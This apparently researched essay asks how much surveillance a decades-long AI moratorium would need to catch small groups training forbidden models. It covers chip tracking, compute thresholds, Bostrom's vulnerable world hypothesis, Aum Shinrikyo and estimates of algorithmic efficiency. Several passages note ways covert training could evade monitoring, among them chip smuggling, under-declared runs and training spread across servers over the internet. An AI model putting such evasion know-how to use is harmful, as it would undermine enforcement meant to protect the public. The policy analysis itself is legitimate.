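# How Much Surveillance Would It Take to Police Small-Scale Illicit AI Training for Decades?

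## What would have to be policed

An AI moratorium is a binding halt on developing artificial intelligence beyond a set level of capability, meant to last years or decades. Its usual target is superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Supporters fear that people would lose control of such a system, and many think it could cause human extinction. No government has adopted a moratorium. The amount of surveillance needed to enforce one would depend on how many chips a forbidden project needs, how much electricity it draws, where it could hide and who would run it.

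More than 71,000 people have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, launched in October 2025. They want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. In a Senate speech on December 1, 2026, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January, according to Gioino (2026) in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

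Neither of the petition's conditions comes with a date, and some advocates expect a long wait. *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan, proposes measures to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares aim to prevent it "for decades" in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument for a halt of that length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the technology. Nobody knows how hard alignment, making a superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend, will be. They therefore argue that governments should prepare for a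 long halt, even if a shorter one turns out to be enough. They would also use the time to work on problems that would remain after alignment, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

Others who worry about the same risks want less time. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, favors stretching development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Some think a short pause might be enough, because AI systems could do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues regard that as a gamble, since it relies on systems that may already be misaligned. The length of a halt matters for enforcement because methods of building AI keep improving. A given result takes less and less computing power, so a thirty-year halt would have to catch much smaller projects than a two-year halt.

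### Training and how to measure it

Training creates or improves a model by using data to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model. Months of training produce a chatbot, which then performs inference each time it answers a question. Proposals for a moratorium aim mainly at training, partly because it needs far more equipment than inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a frontier training run (one that produces a model among the most capable of its day) occupies thousands of chips or more, while running a single copy of the model may take only a few dozen. Copies also spread easily, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police inference as well. Scher and colleagues expect that to require more invasive measures.

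Developers can train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch, which typically takes far less computation than the original run did. This is the obvious route for a small group, because companies have published many large models that anyone can download.

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it uses. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), according to *Large-Scale AI Models*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model above 10^25, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The largest run with a public estimate trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5×10^26 FLOP, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

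Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the power of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022 that performs just under 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues calculate, on somewhat optimistic assumptions about how busy the chip stays, that one H100 would need 117 days for a training run of 10^22 FLOP and 32 years for one of 10^24.

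That is why developers use clusters, sets of chips connected to work on one training run. Sixteen chips in sixteen towns form a cluster only if the links between them carry intermediate results fast enough for the chips to train one model together. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s by Epoch AI's estimate.

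A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a training run must be reported or is forbidden. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the US government of runs above 10^26 FLOP, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Advocates of a moratorium want much lower limits, and Scher and colleagues would ban most runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they use compute because it can be calculated before training, when nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities.

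### Why enforcement usually starts with chips

Besides computing power, AI development needs data, algorithms (the methods of training) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. Large installations are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw as much power as a town. Chips are excludable, since their holder can keep others from using them and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Chips are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. The fourth reason is that very few firms can make them.

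That last point gives governments places to start. A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost all AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. TSMC depends on lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Each of ASML's most advanced machines is the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement estimates that replicating the whole supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade. Ownership is also concentrated, with five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

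Methods and data are different because once they are published, anyone can easily copy them, and deleting the original does nothing to the copies. The same is true of trained models. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. People are harder to copy, but their skill is difficult to measure, and freedom of thought and association rightly limits what a government may do about it.

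MIRI would act on the other inputs anyway. Its *Summary* of the case for a halt proposes measures including restricting the publication of improved algorithms and trying to steer key researchers toward safer work, alongside closely monitoring chips. It does so because better algorithms undermine control over chips. If the same model takes a tenth of the computation to train, a tenth of the chips will be enough.

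The argument for monitoring chips applies to large numbers of them, because a hundred thousand chips are much easier to spot than eight. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, mostly to protect privacy. A long enough moratorium would make that exemption harder to maintain.

### Four sizes of operation

Small-scale illicit training is forbidden training by a person or group with too few chips to need a data centre. Three sizes of equipment fit this description, and a data centre is included for comparison. The times below extend Scher and colleagues' calculation for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The power figures for the three larger sizes exclude cooling and are based on the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for a server with eight H100s.

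| Operation | H100-equivalents | Price of the chips | Power draw | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 100,000 | about $3 billion | about 130 megawatts | under 3 hours |
| Rack | 16 | about $500,000 | about 20 kilowatts | 2 years |
| Server | 8 | about $250,000 | about 10 kilowatts | 4 years |
| Personal computer | a small fraction of 1 | hundreds to a few thousand dollars | under 1 kilowatt | centuries |

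A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the data centre about two months and the rack about a thousand years, so nobody could train a frontier model from scratch on the rack with 2025 methods. But someone could use it to train a downloaded model further, since a run of 10^23 FLOP would take only about ten weeks.

Authorities can detect and monitor a data centre in many ways. Satellites can photograph the building, its substation and its transmission lines, and can detect its heat. The owner has to order thousands of chips and secure a large supply of electricity. Construction crews, cooling technicians and engineers know the site exists. Inspectors inside can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and check what the chips are running.

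A rack of about 16 chips fits in an office or a garage, so satellites would not help find it. Police would mainly have to track the chips through sales records, resale and repair shops, and smuggling routes. They could also pose as buyers or sellers. The rack draws a constant 20 kilowatts, so its electricity use and heat could provide evidence. Its internet connection may also be unusually busy. Someone who knows about the rack, such as a technician or a disaffected partner, might report it. If the group rents its chips from a cloud company, police would need the company's customer records instead of sales records.

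A single server of about eight chips is a metal box that draws about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. Buying one is still unusual enough to leave a trail. Authorities could require the chips to carry firmware (built-in control software) that reports their location. Network traffic matters more at this size because several groups with one server each could try to train a model together over the internet, and authorities could look for the traffic between them.

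Training on an ordinary personal computer produces nearly none of these signs. Hundreds of millions of people own one, and neither the purchase nor the electricity bill sets the offender apart. Enforcers could still watch the internet connection, the person, and the computer itself. Watching the computer would require on-device monitoring, which is hardware or software inside the machine that checks, reports or blocks what it runs. Specialised AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than a standard computer's processor, according to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, although a good graphics card closes part of the gap.

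The personal computer is on the list because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues write that if this progress continued unchecked, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines and call the attempt "certainly not morally desirable". This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as chips, which means researchers would also have to be watched, whatever size of computer they use.

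### Three kinds of violator

How a rack of chips should be policed depends on who owns it. A covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the authorities that enforce a moratorium, might belong to a government, a known company or a small independent group.

A government that cheats controls its own police, so domestic enforcement is no check on it. Other countries have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and whatever inspections the treaty allows, and they cannot easily run sting operations abroad. But they are probably looking for something big, because a state that wanted to overtake everyone else would want thousands of chips. These are hard to power in secret, even inside a mountain. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement roughly estimates that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel generators would burn about a tank truck of fuel every day.

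The authorities already have a known company's address and know roughly how many chips it owns and who works there. It is harder to establish how the company is using the chips, since a company with permission to run old models could train a new one on the same machines, or could report a large run as a small one. Inspectors might compare the company's declarations with its power use, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. These checks are intrusive, but they fall on a limited number of businesses that know they are under inspection.

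A small independent group has no government protecting it, so once police suspect it, they can use all their ordinary powers, including search warrants and informants. But unlike a company, it has no public address, which makes it hard to find. Any system that looks for a few offenders among everyone who owns a powerful computer, or has the skill to use one, must examine a very large number of people who have done nothing wrong. That number grows as the equipment needed for training gets smaller, so small groups determine how far surveillance under a long moratorium would have to reach into ordinary life.

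Secret state projects are relevant here where the same tools work against both them and small groups. These tools include sales records, rewards for informants and efforts against chip smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and a dealer who can supply a ministry can also supply ten people working in a garage.

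## The philosophical argument: when cheap means of destruction call for surveillance

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument that a society might need to watch everyone. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, asks what society would have to do if an invention let a handful of people destroy civilisation. His examples are mostly bombs and germs, and he discusses AI mainly as a surveillance tool. But an AI moratorium would raise the same problem if a small group could ever train a dangerous model in a garage.

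### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than caution. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

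He illustrates this with an alternative history called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicists who discovered this would have wanted to keep it secret, but could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why. If governments had closed the physics departments, idle students would have guessed the reason. Police could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have blown up cities.

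The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

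- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have widely varying motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

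| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual carry it out | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain strong reasons to use destructive power | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| Type-2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
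| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Only Type-1 calls for surveillance of individuals. It depends on both how easy the destructive act is and how much damage one act does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a germ that kills billions, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

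### From deterrence to policing

Ending all research would protect against black balls, but Bostrom considers such a halt a catastrophe in itself. He favours delaying particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. An AI moratorium is such a delay, but his argument for surveillance still applies because somebody has to enforce the moratorium against people who ignore it.

Changing people's motives would reduce the risk less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many destructive people a given black ball would require, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude (one person, ten, a hundred and so on) as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people lowers that number by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). That removes about 5% of the risk if the uncertainty covers six orders of magnitude and about 10% if it covers three, which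 is the range Bostrom gives.

Other remedies fail in particular cases. Governments cannot restrict materials that are already in every home the way they restrict plutonium. Secrecy does not stop other people from making the same discovery. Deterrence does not work on someone who is willing to die, even if the police are certain to catch every culprit.

The remaining option is preventive policing, Bostrom's term for stopping forbidden acts with near-perfect reliability before anyone carries them out. It would also need strong global governance, because the disaster could start in a single country that declined to police its citizens. He compares such a country to a failed state that harbours pirates, even if it declines out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy. The comparison also applies to AI, since a group could train a model in one country and send it to every other.

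### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

To show what intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones point in all directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. Encryption would not hide what people do on their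 computers, because the cameras would record the keyboard and the screen.

He writes that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. In 2019, this was true only if GDP was adjusted for purchasing power (what money buys in each country). Covering about 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion, which was 0.8% of the adjusted GDP of roughly $135 trillion, but 1.2% of GDP at market exchange rates, which was about $88 trillion. By 2025, with 8.2 billion people and a world GDP of about $117 trillion at market rates, the share would have been just under 1% on that measure too. Market rates are probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and data centres, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power to the cost of local officers.

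In the poorest countries, the average cost of $140 is a large share of what a person produces in a year. Richer countries would have to pay for them, because the system works only if it has no gaps. The $140 is also hypothetical and is not based on a costed design. It comes to 38 cents a day, which would pay for almost no human attention, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. That is less far-fetched than it was in 2019. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI dramatically reducing the money and labour needed for large-scale surveillance. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

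He also argues that surveillance may be needed at short notice. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days or hours to respond, but a working Panopticon would take many years to build. One answer is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on.

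Bostrom does not recommend any of this. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He claims only that the hypothesis gives one reason for more surveillance, that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and that other reasons could outweigh it. He had already made the same point after a talk in April 2019, when he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that the idea carried "massive risks". The article's headline, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, misses this distinction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) briefly notes that better surveillance could expose bioterrorists and coup plotters but could also help a regime entrench itself.

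### Could police intercept illicit training?

According to Bostrom, whether police can intercept an act depends on how long it takes, how observable it is, and whether they can distinguish it from behaviour nobody wants to prohibit. He does not apply these tests to AI training.

Police would have far longer to notice an illicit training run than they have to notice a gunman, because a rack of chips would be busy for weeks or years. Better training methods would shorten that time, however. Once the run ends, the group can copy the finished model to other machines, so a raid even one day late could be useless.

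How easily training can be observed depends on the size of the equipment. The freedom tag would help less than one might expect in exposing a small operation, because a computer can train a model for weeks with nobody in the room. The tag would have to detect the preparations, such as buying the chips, connecting them and typing the commands, and its software would have to identify what those commands do.

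Telling forbidden training from permitted work looks like the hardest of the three. The chips used for forbidden training can also run legal models, train small ones and render films. Under a compute threshold, a run becomes illegal only when its total computation passes the limit, and a single hour of computation doesn't reveal that total. If two people each trained a downloaded model further, one to sort medical records and the other to do AI research, their electricity use would look much the same. A nerve gas workshop is easier to judge because few households have an innocent reason to own the ingredients.

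This matters because a system that cannot tell the two apart produces false alarms. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter and the system catches all of them. To keep to that ratio, it could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. Even at that rate, a country the size of the United States would jail more than 30,000 innocent people.

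### Offenders who mean no harm

Illicit training may not be a Type-1 problem. By definition, Type-1 disasters come from people willing to destroy civilisation, but a group might train a dangerous AI for money or prestige, or because it believes its model is safe.

Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under Type-2a, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. That describes companies and states better than it describes a few people with a server. If a small group causes a disaster by mistake, the case looks more like Type-0. But Bostrom reserves that label for technologies that people would use even if they had coordinated properly, and under a moratorium the world has coordinated and decided against such training. Small-scale illicit training therefore fits none of his types neatly,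 since it combines the easy access of Type-1 with ordinary motives and the possibility of an accident.

There may therefore be many more potential offenders, since more people want to get rich than want to destroy the world. Honest error adds to the danger. Bostrom points out that when many actors can each take a step alone, one of them is likely to take it even if it is very unwise. If 300 groups can train a dangerous model, and each independently has a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

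On the other hand, deterrence should work much better on people who hope to enjoy their profits. If the threat of prison cut each group's chance of going ahead to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 300 groups would do so would fall to about 3%. So while few groups have the means, ordinary law enforcement might provide most of the protection that Bostrom expects from preventive policing. It would no longer be enough if the means became common, because with 100,000 capable groups at 0.01% each, at least one would almost certainly go ahead.

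Another difference is that the public may not strongly disapprove of training a model slightly above a legal limit. Bostrom's argument supports the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, such as blowing up a city. Illicit training would look like programming to the neighbours, and people who see nothing wrong with it are less likely to report it.

### How many people want a catastrophe?

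Brewer (2022) objects in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Terrorists often have political aims, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are a smaller group, and she expects them to be less competent and less well connected.

The best test case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that his followers should hasten the apocalypse. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, studied its weapons programmes with the help of insiders. Members of the team interviewed key figures in the cult, some of them on death row, as Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, reports. (He worked on the early stages of the research.)

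Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. The cult brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin, and sprayed large volumes of it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. The liquid had no apparent effect on anyone. Mice given it stayed healthy, and so did a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. The cult used a vaccine strain for its anthrax attacks, which also seem to have harmed no humans, according to Bleek.

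Its chemical weapons did work. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). At the study's launch, Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led it, explained that trained chemists can "follow the recipe", but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

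Aum shows that the apocalyptic residual exists and can attract money and educated people. It kept trying after repeated failures, but remained far from able to cause the catastrophe it wanted, which supports Brewer's doubts about competence. The years that followed also support those doubts. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior American figures predicted terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. Those deadlines passed without an attack on that scale. AI training probably falls between chemistry and bacteriology. Code can be copied perfectly, unlike a bacterial culture, but getting a large training run to work still takes experience.

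The police could have discovered Aum's biological programme much sooner. In 1993 the cult sprayed its anthrax mixture from the roof of a building in a residential district, and neighbours complained about the smell and the slime. Officers visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 attack, Bleek writes. The police needed a laboratory test, and more footage would not have helped if they had left it unexamined too.

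### Could defences keep pace?

A technology may also become less dangerous as other technologies develop. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that fire is less dangerous when people have fire-resistant materials and fire brigades, and that a germ's power to cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems of its hosts. Vaccines and masks might likewise turn a black ball into a grey one, which is harmful but not catastrophic.

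A simple model suggests that faster invention does little by itself to make people safer, although one can argue that it makes them more likely to have the antidote when the danger arrives. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and people draw them all in random order. If they draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together in only 9% of cases, so the black ball still comes first about 45% of the time.

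Bostrom replies that some protective technologies may be much harder to develop than the weapons they guard against, and that the attacker may keep the advantage however far technology advances. Defences must also be in place almost everywhere, because an attacker needs only one gap. The best defence against a dangerous AI might be a stronger AI that its makers can control, but a moratorium would forbid building one. Defenders would have to rely on permitted models and measures such as better computer security and stockpiled vaccines.

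### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Nielsen notes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns every technology people might ever invent. He calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make ruin near-inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He writes that many technology enthusiasts take this view for granted and that some refuse to discuss it. He thinks knowledge can still make either view more or less plausible. For example, nuclear weapons seemed absurd to people who did not know the physics, including Admiral William Leahy, who predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

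The astronomer Milan Ćirković has a different objection to Bostrom's urn metaphor. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply written for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, he argues that inventions grow out of earlier ones rather than arriving at random, so researchers could map the possibilities and identify dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He concedes that critics may find the task too complex, but answers that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible.

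Supporters of an AI moratorium believe they have already identified a black ball. If they are right, they need much less than Bostrom's full system. He wants a general capacity to stop any destructive act, because the next black ball could be anything, whereas a moratorium requires the authorities to detect one kind of activity. His point about timing is also somewhat weaker here, because the computation needed for a given result has fallen over years, so governments could extend their monitoring in steps. They would face something like his blogger only if somebody suddenly published a vastly better method.

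### Would milder measures be enough?

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures. In biology, these include background checks for laboratory staff, tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. The equivalent for AI would be to let people rent powerful chips from a few supervised companies but not own them. Even the freedom tag has a limited version, which only people on a list of "heightened concern" would wear.

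Brewer prefers several overlapping defences to one universal system, which would be a single point of failure and might make people careless about everything else. She thinks ubiquitous surveillance would probably do more harm than good. She considers it very unlikely that well-meaning people would run it effectively, with democratic consent and in every country, and she expects it to discourage unusual ideas even if they did. Her point about covering every country seems especially strong for AI, because a group monitored closely at home could move to a country without such monitoring.

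Ćirković worries that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising their victims. A novel is weak evidence, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens his argument. If halving the residual removes only 5% to 10% of the risk, doubling it adds only about as much, so an effective surveillance system could easily offset the risk from the extra enemies it created. By the same reasoning, deradicalisation would achieve little on its own.

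Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty, and proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that it will suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among parties with different motives, because that leaves obvious improvements to try. Bostrom has a similar idea, in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. Neither offers a worked-out design.

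Bostrom objects to all partial measures because they cover only some dangers and may be temporary. For AI, the serious problem is that they may be temporary. Supervised renting would work as long as dangerous training needs chips that ordinary people do not own, and how long that lasts depends on how quickly training methods improve.

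## Measured trends: how fast the computation needed is falling

If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls quickly, authorities that begin a moratorium by monitoring data centres will be searching for server racks in garages within a decade, but if it falls slowly, controls on large clusters could work for decades. The evidence allows for either, since the error bars on published estimates run from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold fall per year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

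### The estimate that others start from

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers infer it by comparing models from different years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for more than 400 language models, 231 of which came with enough detail to use. The tests measured how badly each model predicted the next word of a text. Leaving out minor terms, they fitted this equation to the errors:

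L = A / (N·e^(a·t))^α + B / (D·e^(b·t))^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. Because of the terms in e, a newer model counts as having more parameters and more text than it really has. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the rates a and b add together, and the computation needed for a given error halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

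According to the fit, the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is roughly a threefold fall per year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The transformer, a 2017 design that nearly all language models now use, on its own reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7 (interval 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

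The interval is probably too narrow. Developers improved their methods and increased their budgets at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. The equation also assumes that everyone had equally good methods in any given year. Parker Whitfill argues that progress might be as much as nine times slower without that assumption. With updated data, Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

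Compounding the trend in the 2024 paper gives a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but the data contain no example of even a 10,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues therefore see no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. This matters for policing because a group in a garage would need something close to that.

### Why the newer estimates are higher

The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Much recent progress has come from later stages, such as training models to reason step by step before they answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) captured some of this progress by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, so that models could be compared even if they had never taken the same test. Its main method gives a sixfold fall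 per year in the computation needed, and two alternatives give 10-fold and 20-fold falls, according to Epoch AI's summary. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) relies on a halving every 4.5 months, which is close to the lowest of these rates.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty, wrote for MIRI. He measured how fast the least computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls once somebody has reached that level. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across ability levels was 16-fold per year, and his weighted average was almost 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, which one commenter took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter added that newer models are more likely to be tuned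 to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to inference. The commenter still forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year by Scher's measure. Scher expects about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies and wrote Epoch AI's survey, now guesses 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three well-known figures of about three- to fourfold per year measure different things, one of them the cost of inference.

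The catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the computation needed would fall under a moratorium, because some of the speed comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the computation. But distillation only reduces the computation needed for an ability that another model already has. As long as a moratorium had worked, there would be no dangerous model to learn from, and a small group would have to train the first one without this shortcut.

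### How much of the gain reaches small groups

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of computation at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important improvements. They trained models with at most 29 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same result. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than twofold. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for the improvements they did not test brought the total to less than 100-fold for 2012 to 2023, far below 22,000-fold.

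Scale seems to explain much of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended such trends to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as the size of a notable training run in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, both of which help mainly in large runs. They conclude that better methods have helped developers with large budgets much more than small developers, whose gains were closer to those from better hardware.

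Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used a different method and reached a similar figure: the computation needed fell by only 1.57-fold per year. They combined training recipes and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, which is about seven hours' work for one H100. Better text contributed a factor of 12 over the whole period and better models a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale total, spread over eleven years, also comes to at most about 1.5-fold per year.

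This dependence on scale is the best reason to think that small-scale illicit training will stay weak for a long time, but it applies less well to a rack than it first appears. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year. That is far less than a frontier run uses, but it is 20,000 times Patel and Han's largest run and well above the size at which Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3,360-fold (about 2.1-fold per year). A rack would therefore have benefited from most of the past gains. The argument now depends on whether future methods will help at 10^23 FLOP or only at 10^26 and above, which no experiment has tested. The 3,360-fold figure is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments tens of thousands of times smaller.

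### Cheaper chips and wider access

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model. OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, according to Epoch AI.

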